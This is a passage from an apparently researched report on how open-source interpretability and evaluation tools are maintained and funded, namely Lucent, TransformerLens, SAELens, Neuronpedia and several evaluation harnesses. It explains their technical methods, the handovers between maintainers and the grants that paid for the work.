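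Beginners had a harder time. The owner of one GitHub fork of Lucent wrote that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer worked with the default libraries in Colab, probably because of newer versions of PyTorch and of kornia, an image-processing library. The owner aimed to repair Lucent, if possible, and perhaps simplify it for students. The notice is undated, so it may be older or newer than the last push to Lucent that Ecosyste.ms recorded, on 21 March 2025. No new numbered release followed the March changes, so the installation command in the README still installs the 2021 release.

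Researchers copied all of Lucent into their own repository on GIN, a hosting service for research data. This is close to the partial fork that Hinsen suggests for small libraries, but changes in PyTorch could still break their project.

For people who wanted to stay with TensorFlow, *Luna* introduced a feature visualisation package built around TensorFlow 2, citing Lucid's lack of support for that version. The package is inspired by Lucid but is not a fork of it, so old Lucid notebooks need rewriting to use it. Lucent's developers, by contrast, recreated some of the original notebooks themselves.

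### The framework and the people

Lucid's notebooks stopped working in Colab when Google removed TensorFlow 1, almost three years after the release of TensorFlow 2. That left plenty of time to port the library, and it seems one person could have done it. Lim released Lucent, a PyTorch port, twelve days after creating its repository, though he may have started earlier and the first version was rough. PyTorch also suits the task because a program can attach a function to any layer and read its output as the model runs. A careful port to TensorFlow 2 would probably have taken longer, but more likely months than years.

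When Microscope came out, members of the Clarity team were maintaining Lucid and using it heavily but still had not moved it to TensorFlow 2, so the departure of the people who knew the code cannot fully explain the lack of a port either. TensorFlow 1 did what they needed, and porting would have taken time from the research. Even then, nobody's job included the needs of outside users. Once Lucid's developers had moved on to other work, nobody had a research reason to maintain it.

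Lucent, which is built on PyTorch, is the best available comparison, because PyTorch had no break in those years as deep as the one between TensorFlow 1 and 2. Lucent still stopped working in Colab after a series of ordinary updates with no new release of its own. A more stable framework would therefore probably have delayed Lucid's failure without preventing it, which makes the lack of a committed maintainer the more important cause. The comparison is imperfect because Lucent never had Lucid's large team or its following (623 stars against 4,683). A few months of paid work in 2021 could probably have kept Lucid's notebooks running after Colab dropped TensorFlow 1, but someone would later have had to adapt them to the updates that broke Lucent.

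## TransformerLens: a library passed between maintainers

Neel Nanda published TransformerLens in 2022 and later stopped working on it, much as Lucid's developers did with theirs. At least three people have since maintained the library, and the latest published a redesigned version in April 2026. They became maintainers mostly through personal contacts, and small grants paid for part of the work.

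### Reading and changing activations

A language model such as GPT-2 splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of blocks. Each block adds to the numbers in every list. The model then turns the final lists into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Ordinary software for running models returns these scores and normally discards the numbers in between. TransformerLens provides a named access point, called a hook, at each place in the calculation where a researcher might want to look, such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` for the numbers that enter the first block.

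`run_with_cache` returns the model's scores and a stored copy of the activation at each hook. To change an activation, a researcher writes a short function and passes it to `run_with_hooks` with the name of a hook. When the calculation reaches that hook, the library calls the function on the activation and continues with the result. For example, a function that returns only zeros removes that activation's contribution.

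Many interpretability papers combine the two calls in a method called activation patching. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the first sentence and stores its activations, then runs the altered sentence with one stored activation put in place of its own. With *L* standing for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the share of the original behaviour that this one activation restores is

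(*L* patched − *L* altered) / (*L* original − *L* altered)

If *L* is 4 for the original sentence, −2 for the altered one and 1 after patching, the activation restores half of the behaviour. Researchers repeat this for each block and token to find where the model keeps the relevant information.

The same code works on every model that TransformerLens supports because the hooks have the same names in all of them. Most of the library's maintenance work is keeping that true as new models appear.

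### Nanda and Bloom

Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic, where researchers had the closed tool Garçon. He writes in the TransformerLens README that he became extremely frustrated with the open-source alternatives after he left and began independent research. Good software existed for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals. He also wanted people outside industry to be able to enter the field. When he recorded an interview for Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, he was about to join DeepMind's interpretability team.

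Joseph Bloom, who had studied computational biology and statistics, built on TransformerLens before he became a maintainer. The README's examples include his scripts for interpreting decision transformers, models that choose actions instead of words. In his profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, Bloom described himself as an independently funded research engineer and "one of two current maintainers of TransformerLens". It is unclear when he took on the role. Nanda probably chose him, since the project was Nanda's and Nanda later supervised Bloom's research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's profile page *Joseph Bloom* confirms both the supervision and the maintainer role.

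Bloom's funders were paying for research. *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $50,000 for six months of his work on circuits in decision transformers. In a later progress report on Manifund, Bloom judged his progress by new methods and findings, and said he had asked his two main donors before changing his topic to sparse autoencoders. He had six more months of research funding from another grant. He did not mention TransformerLens in the progress report, so any time he spent on the library was either in addition to the work he had promised or taken from it.

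### Bryce Meyer inherits a backlog

At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer whether he would like to become primary maintainer, and Meyer started part-time a few days later. Meyer was a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience, mostly outside AI. He had been involved in AI safety for about nine months, and the Long-Term Future Fund had awarded him $50,000 in August 2023 to build open-source interpretability tools. Bloom later joined the UK AI Security Institute, where he leads a team on model transparency.

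Meyer reported in the TransformerLens 2.0 announcement that many pull requests had been waiting for quite some time when he took over the popular library. In his first month, he and the contributors dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people, but many reported issues were still open.

The code needed attention too. One file had grown to nearly 3,000 lines and held 18 interdependent classes. Developers had put every change straight into the branch from which the project generated its documentation, so people who installed the released package sometimes read about functions they did not have. Developers had also renamed parts of the library within the 1.x series, and Meyer found a handful of these breaking changes while updating old demonstrations. He thought a full inventory would probably waste time, so he started afresh with version 2.0 and a promise of compatibility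 until 3.0. (At the last minute he also removed a recently added sparse autoencoder class in favour of Bloom's SAELens.)

Meyer described himself as an engineer, not a researcher, and talked to about a dozen users to learn what they needed. His background suited the work. But researchers who maintain a library get a working tool for their next paper, and Meyer had no papers that depended on TransformerLens. He hoped to work on it full-time for at least a year, so he needed funding.

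### The 2025 appeal

In 2025 Meyer asked for that money on Manifund. He wanted $10,000 to spend two months on a new way of loading models, later released as TransformerBridge, and $3,000 for his mentee Fabian, who had contributed to the library over the previous year. Any further money would go to general upkeep, and the full goal of $30,000 would let Meyer manage the library for the rest of 2025.

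These are small sums. If the $10,000 was for full-time work, it amounts to $60,000 a year, and a self-employed person usually has to cover insurance and holidays out of that. Bergal and colleagues say that the Long-Term Future Fund commonly offers about 70% of what a grantee could earn in industry. By that rule, $60,000 corresponds to an industry salary of about $86,000, which is low for an American software engineer with Meyer's experience. If he meant to work part-time, the rate was better, but he had less time for the library.

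Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and funded the project for two months. He declared a conflict of interest because he had created TransformerLens and several of his own projects would benefit from the new design, though he had no financial stake and had not been involved in the library for a while. Few donors could have judged the proposal better, but the main evidence of demand, the complaints about model support that Nanda said he often heard, came from people in his own circle.

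Another supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, claimed that more than 500 public repositories on GitHub relied on the package, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Such a count is a poor measure of current use because it gives a student's finished exercise the same weight as an active research project. Callum McDougall gave a better indication of the library's reach when he called it invaluable to ARENA, a course where many newcomers learn interpretability. He wrote the course's interpretability tutorials using TransformerLens.

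In a later update, most likely from the second half of 2025, Meyer reported that version 3 was in beta and covered about 90% of what users did with version 2. He said full-time development was funded until the end of the year but did not name the source. EA Funds is now closing the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported him earlier, and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that will give fast, early-stage grants and try to increase the number of organisations in the field. A maintainer could still apply, but a four-year-old library is an awkward fit for early-stage grants.

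### Jonah Larson finishes the redesign

Jonah Larson had spent a decade writing enterprise software and had worked with Meyer at a previous job. Meyer introduced him to interpretability. Larson followed the work on version 3 from the summer of 2025, began contributing that autumn and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Larson published version 3.0 on 17 April.

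Larson had therefore been involved in the project for several months before he became responsible for it. He inherited a long-running development branch and a design that was largely Meyer's, and Meyer answered his questions while Larson finished the release. Larson credits Meyer with much of the result. A copy of the README from June 2026 still names both men as maintainers. In the announcement, Larson offers users time in his calendar and promises a survey, but he does not say who, if anyone, pays him.

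### Adding a model to the old design

TransformerLens 1 and 2 used one implementation, `HookedTransformer`, for every model. To add an architecture, a contributor extended it with whatever was new about the model, converted the published weights to the library's format, and checked that the logits matched those from Hugging Face's version. In 2024 Meyer found that many people did not know how to begin, and that it was hard to ensure agreement with Hugging Face.

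The difficulty lies in details that do not stop a model from running. Llama models, for instance, represent a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. For the token at position *m*, pair number *i* turns through the angle

*m* × *b*^(−2*i*/*d*)

where *d* is the length of the list and *b* is a constant called the rotary base. With *b* = 10,000, the pair halfway along the list turns by 1 radian at position 100. With *b* = 500,000, the value for Llama 3, it turns by only 0.14. A library that uses the wrong base still produces logits and raises no error, but a researcher who interprets the activations is studying a model that nobody trained.

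Contributors repeatedly had to correct such details, according to the notes in TransformerLens' *Releases*. Version 2.8.1 corrected the rotary base for the Llama 3.1 series and added support for the modified formula that those models use. Version 2.9.0 stopped BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, from producing strange outputs when the library reused stored calculations. Version 2.15.0 repaired compatibility with Llama 3.3, and 2.15.1 corrected the rotary code again. Hugging Face's developers maintain their own code for all these models, so much of this work went into matching behaviour that already existed elsewhere.

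Supporting even one model architecture could take the work of several people. A volunteer who now works at Apollo Research says on their GitHub profile that their most notable contribution to TransformerLens was support for BERT, an older language model from Google. Another contributor extended that support in version 2.15.0. Other maintenance continued at the same time. Version 2.9.1 was released because an outside package changed, and version 2.14.1 because the library had not allowed newer versions of PyTorch.

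### Wrapping the Hugging Face model

In 2024, Meyer had considered several possible solutions, including a general wrapper for Hugging Face models, plug-ins that other people could publish separately, and a reorganised configuration system. The wrapper became `TransformerBridge`, which uses adapters to locate the attention, normalisation and other parts of each Hugging Face model so that it can attach the hooks.

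| Task for one new architecture | `HookedTransformer` (versions 1 and 2) | `TransformerBridge` (version 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's calculation | Reproduce it in the shared implementation | Use Hugging Face's code |
| Weights | Convert them to the library's format | Leave them as published |
| Hooks | Already in the shared implementation | Match them to Hugging Face's components in an adapter |
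| Checking | Compare logits with Hugging Face's | Run the verification suite |
| Later corrections by Hugging Face | Copy them by hand | Arrive with the next update |
| Later restructuring by Hugging Face | Affects mainly the loading of weights | Can break the adapter |

Writing an adapter takes much less work than reimplementing a model, but it still requires somebody who understands both the new model and the bridge. New architectures will also keep needing new adapters. Larson wants contributors to be able to write them without deep knowledge of the internals, and he is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft them.

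The advertised coverage of 9,000 models counts every published model that belongs to a supported architecture, and the project separately lists the ones its developers have verified end to end. The general verification suite does not work for Mamba, a family of models without attention, because its authors assumed a transformer. The developers wrote 81 separate tests for the Mamba adapters, but Larson still calls the implementations rough.

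The last row of the table shows the main new risk. Hugging Face announced in its *transformers 5.0.0* release notes that it would publish a minor version every week instead of every five weeks. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 on 29 October 2026. Most of these updates probably don't affect the adapters, but someone has to check. The move to version 5 has already required small repairs. Commit notes in a copy of the repository, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, mention a setting that Hugging Face had removed, and documentation tests that now accept a range of values because exact numbers were not stable enough.

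### The cost of keeping old code working

Version 3 could have broken most existing notebooks. Larson avoided that by keeping `HookedTransformer` alongside the bridge and adding a compatibility layer that lets old code run on the new design. For example, the new design renames `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` to `blocks.0.hook_in`, and the layer accepts either name. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, a typical notebook needs a new import, a new loading call and, to match its old results, a call to `enable_compatibility_mode`.

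That last call restores the old loader's default alterations to the weights, which leave a model's predictions unchanged but make its internals easier to analyse. One alteration moves the learned scaling factors of each normalisation step into the layer that follows it. Another subtracts an average from the weights that write into the token lists, since the next normalisation would remove it anyway. The simplest centres the logits, so that logits of 5, 3 and 1 for three possible tokens become 2, 0 and −2. The model still assigns the tokens the same probabilities, but a researcher who measures how much one part of the model added to the first token's logit will get a different answer than before centring.

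Such alterations are not safe for every architecture. Llama's normalisation, for example, does not subtract an average, so centring the weights that write into its lists would change its predictions. The maintainers have to know which alterations suit which architecture, and now also have to keep analyses working with the old implementation, the bridge on unaltered weights, and the bridge in compatibility mode. Larson writes that aliases have "a real maintenance cost" and that he may remove the old names in version 4.

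Testing has already suffered. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide, the developers have set aside the acceptance tests for `HookedTransformer` because tests were interfering with one another. Until those tests are restored, changes to its internals are "essentially untested at the acceptance level". Larson had promised to treat anything that worked in version 2 and fails in version 3 as a bug, but without the tests a user may be the first to find one. Published results that rely on the old implementation therefore have the weakest protection.

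The developers want to end the duplication by removing `HookedTransformer`. In April Larson described this as an intention that still needed an official decision, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* now warns that the next major version will not include it. Removal would reduce the maintainers' work, but downstream users would have to migrate old notebooks or pin version 3, which would not be updated for new releases of PyTorch and Python. Anyone on Python 3.8 or 3.9 is already limited to version 2.

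### Since the release

Larson expected to follow 3.0 quickly with small corrective releases and to spend the first month on bugs and pending pull requests. The clearest sign that work continued is the README, which by June described more than 50 architecture families, up from 48 in the announcement. This modest increase does not show how quickly the maintainers now respond to users.

Some gaps in the bridge matter most to people with large models. Version 3.0 dropped the loading options that spread a model over several graphics processors, and Larson hoped to settle on a replacement within three months. The best-known alternative for researchers who cannot wait is nnsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University. It wraps PyTorch models directly, so it never needed a separate implementation of each architecture. Its users generally work with each model's own component names, whereas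 TransformerLens users can move an analysis between models without renaming anything.

Slow support for new models gave researchers a reason to switch, and Meyer found in 2024 that it was one of the most common complaints. The number who switched is hard to establish, because a repository can depend on both libraries, and an inactive one still lists whichever it used last. TransformerBridge removes much of the reason to switch, but researchers had been asking for better model support for at least two years before it arrived.

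### Successors found through acquaintances

Bloom found Meyer in a conversation, and Meyer found Larson among his former colleagues. A maintainer can publish code that thousands of people will install without reading it, so it makes sense to choose a successor whose work the current maintainer has seen. Recruiting this way also brought in two experienced engineers whom a call for volunteers among interpretability researchers might not have reached.

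But finding a new maintainer this way depends heavily on luck. The outgoing maintainer must know a capable person who is free at the right moment and willing to accept uncertain pay. Before Meyer arrived, pull requests sat unanswered while the maintainers were busy with research. If Larson had been busy in February 2026, the redesign would have been stuck in beta as its main designer stepped back. TransformerLens did find new maintainers, but libraries whose maintainers asked around and found nobody leave much less of a record.

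The overlap between Meyer and Larson probably mattered more than their acquaintance. Larson already knew the new code when he took charge, and he could ask its designer about the rest. A project can arrange such an overlap by paying a second person before the first one leaves, without relying on friendship. The closest thing to this in the 2025 appeal was the $3,000 for Meyer's mentee, less than a quarter of the $13,000 that Meyer requested for the two months.

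## Sparse autoencoder tools: SAELens, its alternatives and Neuronpedia

In 2024 Bryce Meyer removed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) class from TransformerLens and left SAE support to SAELens, a library that Joseph Bloom had started. Several other groups had written their own SAE libraries. Most of this code dates from 2023 and 2024, when SAEs were among the most popular methods in interpretability. In 2025 some research teams lost confidence in the method, which gave the maintainers a reason to stop maintaining their tools. Neuronpedia is a website, so its developer has to pay for servers every month as well as keep the code working.

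### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little by reading activations one number at a time. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. For a list of activations *x*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

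*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

The first line gives each feature a strength, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second line multiplies each feature's direction (a column of *D*) by its strength and adds up the results, which gives *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this quantity small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by λ. The penalty includes ‖*dᵢ*‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. One widely used SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model describes the 2,304 activations at each token with about 16,000 features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token.

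The penalty also weakens features that should be strong, and researchers proposed several ways to avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest features. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero. For example, if four features have scores of 5, 2, 0.4 and −1 before the last step, ReLU gives 5, 2, 0.4 and 0. TopK with *k* = 2 gives 5, 2, 0 and 0, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1, 3, 0.2 and 1 gives 5, 0, 0.4 and 0. Later, Matryoshka SAEs introduced nested groups of features, each of which has to reconstruct the activations without the rest, and matching pursuit SAEs picked features one at a time. Every variant needs its own training code and settings, so someone has to extend a library before it can train a new variant.

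### Overlapping libraries

Four of the best-known tools train SAEs, and two others display or compare the results.

| Tool | Main developers | What it does differently |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong, David Chanin | Trains and loads many kinds of SAE and works closely with TransformerLens |
| dictionary_learning | Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen, Aaron Mueller | Collects activations with nnsight and can train several SAEs side by side |
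| Sparsify | EleutherAI | Offers few options and computes activations during training instead of storing them |
| Overcomplete | Thomas Fel | Concentrates on vision models |
| SAE-Vis | Callum McDougall | Draws a dashboard for each feature |
| SAEBench | Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others | Tests finished SAEs against one another |

The libraries overlap partly because several groups started at about the same time. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months and also supported Hoagy Cunningham. Both were independent researchers who used SAEs to find readable features in language models. Anthropic published similar work around the same time (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). Neither group had an established shared library to adopt. SAE training code is also short, so a researcher with a new variant could probably write it from scratch faster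 than they could learn someone else's library.

People ran into problems when they tried to use each other's SAEs. Besides the numbers in *W* and *D*, a program needs details such as which layer the activations came from, whether to subtract *b* first, how to rescale the activations, and which rule to apply at the end. Libraries store these details differently, and a program that gets one wrong may still run. If it treats the JumpReLU SAE in the example above as an ordinary one, it gives a strength of 2 to a feature that should be off.

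SAELens has largely become the common library through which other programs read SAEs, which reduces the number of format converters needed. If four libraries each have their own format, three programs that read SAEs would need twelve converters to support them all, but only four if they read through one common library. In the current documentation, SAELens' developers explain how to write a loader for SAEs made with other software and ask users to contribute good ones.

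The code that loads SAEs also needs repairs. When the SAELens developers added Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large public collection of SAEs, they also had to improve the Gemma 2 loader and the handling of its settings, according to the change notes copied in Safety's *Sae-lens*. One change was to "handle hook z weirdness better" (hook z is the TransformerLens access point for the output of each attention head). In version 4.1.1, according to Safety, they corrected two functions that could load different settings for the same SAE.

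Researchers also duplicated the training of SAEs. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* lists two sets, both dated July 2024, one from EleutherAI and one from OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University. Unlike writing the same loader twice, training a second set may have been useful, because comparing independently trained SAEs is a way to find out which features are artefacts of the training.

### From Bloom's account to Decode Research

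Bloom kept SAELens in his personal GitHub account. When version 6 came out in July 2025, its migration guide was still at a web address under his name. The code and documentation are now under Decode Research, a small organisation co-founded by Johnny Lin, the developer of Neuronpedia. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) called SAELens "Decode's library" and named Chanin as its active developer.

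Decode lost two of its three early members. Bloom went to the UK AI Security Institute, and then Tigges, who had the main research background, decided to leave. Neel Nanda asked Chanin to apply for a grant, and wrote in a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* that he funded the request in full. Nanda thought the organisation needed someone with research experience alongside Lin, whose strengths were in engineering. Chanin already knew the code, and the description of version 3.9.2 in SAELens' *SAE Lens* lists him and Bloom as the maintainers, so he had longer to prepare than Meyer did at TransformerLens.

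Version 6 of SAELens removed many accumulated options. In the migration guide, the developers explain that the number of settings confused new users and that good practice in SAE training had changed rapidly. They deleted, among other things, a method for reviving features that never activate and several ways of setting the SAE's starting values. Each kind of SAE now has its own class with only the settings it needs. The developers also separated the training code from the parts specific to language models, so users can train SAEs on vision models, which had been Overcomplete's speciality.

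The developers expected most users to load existing SAEs rather than train new ones, and disrupted those users least. The old loading call still works but gives a warning. People who train SAEs had to rewrite their configuration files, and some defaults changed, including the starting threshold for JumpReLU SAEs, which rose from 0.001 to 0.01. A researcher who relied on the defaults could train a different SAE after the update without changing that setting.

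The first trial release of SAELens version 6 appeared on 26 April 2025 and the full release on 14 July, according to piwheels' *sae-lens*. The developers kept updating version 5 until two days before the full release. Three more releases of version 6 followed within four days.

Consolidation is still partial. In May 2026 Karvonen, a developer of dictionary_learning, contributed SAEs for four Qwen models to Neuronpedia. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) credits Chanin with the SAELens support for these SAEs. Other researchers can keep their own training code as long as Chanin keeps writing loaders. This divides the work efficiently but makes more people depend on him.

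### Neuronpedia's monthly bill

Neuronpedia has a page for nearly every feature it hosts, showing the texts that activate the feature most strongly and usually an explanation written by a language model. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether the feature responds, or turn the feature up and watch the model's output change. Users run a library on their own computers, but Neuronpedia's users depend on Lin's servers. If nobody paid for the servers, they would lose access even if the code were perfectly maintained.

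Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the site in the summer of 2023 as a game in which players wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, about half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 he closed the game and, with Bloom's guidance, turned the site into a research tool. The two started with about 295,000 feature pages for SAEs that Bloom had trained.

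His appeal for money on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* shows what this arrangement cost him. Lin wrote that he did all the coding, design, operations, bug fixing, testing and grant applications himself, and worked 70 or more hours a week. His earlier funding had run out by 9 February 2024, and he was paying for the site personally. He asked for $250,000 for a year, which he broke down as follows:

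| Item | Lin's estimate | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year | $90,000 |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 a month | $36,000–60,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month | $36,000 |
| Living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month | $60,000–84,000 |
| Total | | $222,000–270,000 |

Servers made up less than a quarter of the request, even though not paying for them could shut the site down. At the time, Neuronpedia hosted only GPT-2 Small, which can just about run without graphics processors. Lin warned that hosting a larger model would cost far more.

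The known grants before the appeal were much smaller. Austin Chen of Manifund had given Lin $2,500 for the first version, while estimating that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market, and another funder had contributed $25,000. After the appeal, the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, supported the project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $133,000 for Decode Research from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, about half of what Lin had asked for to run Neuronpedia alone.

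The money went through Ashgro, a charity that acts as Decode's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor receives donations and handles the accounts for a project that isn't a registered charity. This lets a very small team accept charitable grants, but it doesn't bring in any money itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants has no entry under Decode's name for 2025 or 2026, although Decode may not have applied. The only donor shown on the public donation page, *Decode*, is Chanin, the maintainer of SAELens.

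Decode also received money for a specific job. In Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, the team asked for money to produce pages and explanations for 40 million Gemma Scope features, and said it would spend all of it on computing. Such a grant is easy to justify because the funder can see exactly what it buys, but it leaves the recipient with 40 million more pages to store and serve, without money to do so. The data also needed later work, and by November 2025 Decode had replaced many of the Gemma Scope explanations with better ones, as Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes.

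### Releasing the code and the data

In March 2025 Lin published Neuronpedia's code, along with more than 4 TB of data covering 11 models and over 60 million features. He and his collaborators had stopped most other development for about two months to clean up and document the code. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) named poor documentation as the biggest risk, and the team had not yet written tests for all the services. He expected Decode to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations in the near term.

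The release makes the data much easier to preserve than the service. At a typical cloud price of about $23 per terabyte a month, storing 4 TB costs roughly $92 a month, before any download charges. Running the models costs more, because each one has to stay loaded in a graphics processor's memory between requests. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 Small takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte, while Llama 3.3 70B, which Neuronpedia added in November 2025, takes up 140 GB. Lin limits the expense by storing the results of earlier requests and restricting how much each user can request. If Decode ran out of money, another organisation could keep the finished pages online fairly cheaply without the live experiments.

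Neuronpedia's code is still in Lin's personal GitHub account, where Ecosyste.ms counted 72 open issues in spring 2026. Lin has since taken on another program, interp-engine, which runs models for Neuronpedia and gives access to 34 standard points inside each one (Lin 2026, *Introducing*). He measured its throughput at more than 40 times that of Hugging Face's Transformers on some large models, which lets the site host bigger models and relax its limits. He also compared its results with those of other programs for more than 50 models and found errors in some of the others. Neuronpedia had already adopted nnsight for several models, and Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes modifying another program to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model. Interpretability teams are now duplicating the software that runs models, much as they duplicated SAE training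 code in 2024, and somebody will have to adapt each program to new architectures.

### When a method loses favour

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, published disappointing results for SAEs. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples) detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers that used SAE features. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. In the same year AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford researchers, found that SAEs were worse than simpler methods at steering a model's output. Lin added the benchmark's set of concepts to Neuronpedia as an alternative to SAE features.

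DeepMind's announcement does not seem to have hurt SAELens. The first trial release of version 6 came a month later, and by January 2026 Chanin had added matching pursuit and Matryoshka SAEs and Anthropic's method of training JumpReLU SAEs. Nanda supported SAELens, so he evidently still thought it worth funding, whatever his team's priorities. DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, which has more than 64 million features for ten Gemma 3 models. That is more than Neuronpedia's collection held in March 2025, though Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer does.

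Neuronpedia changed more. The main announcements on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, moved from SAEs to circuit tracing in June 2025, natural language autoencoders in May 2026 and the Jacobian Lens in July 2026. Natural language autoencoders are pairs of models that translate activations into text and back. Lin and Chanin's announcement of the natural language autoencoders also includes eight new SAEs, but near the end. The criticism of SAEs may have contributed to this shift, but so did new methods from Anthropic, which worked with Neuronpedia on several of them.

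Maintaining SAE tools is still useful even if the critics are right. Checking a paper's claim about a particular feature requires the original SAE and software that loads it correctly. Some SAEs may also have performed badly because of how researchers trained them, and finding out requires good training code. Chanin has studied feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate where it should because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. Newer methods also draw on this work. Circuit tracing uses transcoders, and Chanin trained SAEs for experiments with early natural language autoencoders.

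The argument against continued maintenance is that Chanin and Lin have little time to spare, and every new model brings requests for new SAEs, feature pages and explanations. If interest in SAEs keeps fading, the training code should go into maintenance mode first, because only researchers developing new SAEs need it to keep up with the latest variants. The loaders serve more people and should need less work, since published SAEs don't change, though PyTorch updates may still require fixes. Neuronpedia could similarly keep its stored pages and switch off live access to the least-used models.

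Chanin's research gives him a reason to fix SAELens largely regardless of how many other people use it. Lucid's developers had the same kind of reason until they moved on to other models, and SAELens would be in a similar position if Chanin switched to a different method before finding a successor.

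## Evaluation harnesses hosted by institutions: HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect

SAELens depends on one researcher whose interests could change. An evaluation harness hosted by an institution should be safer, because a university, non-profit or government body can replace a maintainer who leaves. Three of the best-known harnesses have such hosts. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) created HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), EleutherAI hosts lm-evaluation-harness, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created Inspect. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. The other two remain in development, with very different kinds of support.

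### One test, from question to score

A harness has four main parts. A task definition specifies the source of the test questions, the wording of the prompt and the correct answers. A model connector, or backend, sends the prompt to a model on the researcher's own machine or on a company's servers. A scorer turns the answers into a number, and a leaderboard compares these numbers across models. Inspect names some of these parts differently. According to *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit built on Inspect, a task holds the data, a solver (usually a language model) produces the answers, and a scorer judges them.

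The connector depends most on decisions made elsewhere. Take HellaSwag, a test in which the model has to pick the most plausible ending for a short passage. For multiple-choice tests like this one, lm-evaluation-harness normally doesn't ask the model to write an answer. It submits the passage with each ending in turn and obtains the probability that the model assigns to each token *t* of that ending. The ending's score is the sum

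Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | passage, *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁)

If four endings score −2.2, −3.5, −5.1 and −6.0, the harness records the first as the model's choice.

This method works only if the model's provider reports probabilities for text that the user supplies. According to the table of connectors in EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, OpenAI's older completions interface reports these probabilities, but OpenAI's chat interface and both of Anthropic's return only text. If a company moves its models from the first kind of interface to the second, nobody can run the test on them any more, even though the questions, right answers and scoring formula haven't changed.

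A maintainer then has to write a new connector and a second version of the test, which prompts the model for a letter and extracts it from the reply with a text pattern. The second version measures something slightly different, so results from the two versions shouldn't share a leaderboard. For example, if the pattern misses 4% of the correct replies, a model that gets 80% of the questions right will score 76.8%. EleutherAI advises people who test closed chat models to read a few sample outputs first to check that the harness extracts the answers properly.

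Most changes are smaller than this, but they keep coming. In version 0.4.10, Sutawika and colleagues corrected the connector's list of Anthropic models and replaced code that the developers of vLLM, a program for running models quickly, had marked for removal. In version 0.4.12, they updated every reference to CohereForAI, an organisation that had changed its name to CohereLabs. They also made the harness reject attempts to switch on thinking mode, in which reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, for tests scored by probabilities. Previously, such runs would fail without a warning.

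### Where harnesses fail

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 harnesses and sorted 16,560 of their GitHub issues by cause and by the stage of work affected. A language model did most of the sorting, and its stage labels matched the researchers' own for 94% of a sample. The most commonly affected stage, with 41.4% of issues, was loading models, test data and judges (models that grade other models' answers). Problems with remote interfaces, such as failed logins, changed addresses and request limits, accounted for 48.5% of the issues about preparing models, and problems loading stored test data accounted for 76.4% of those about preparing inputs. In one case, a legal dataset used by lm-evaluation-harness became unavailable after a configuration change on Hugging Face's site, although the harness itself had not changed.

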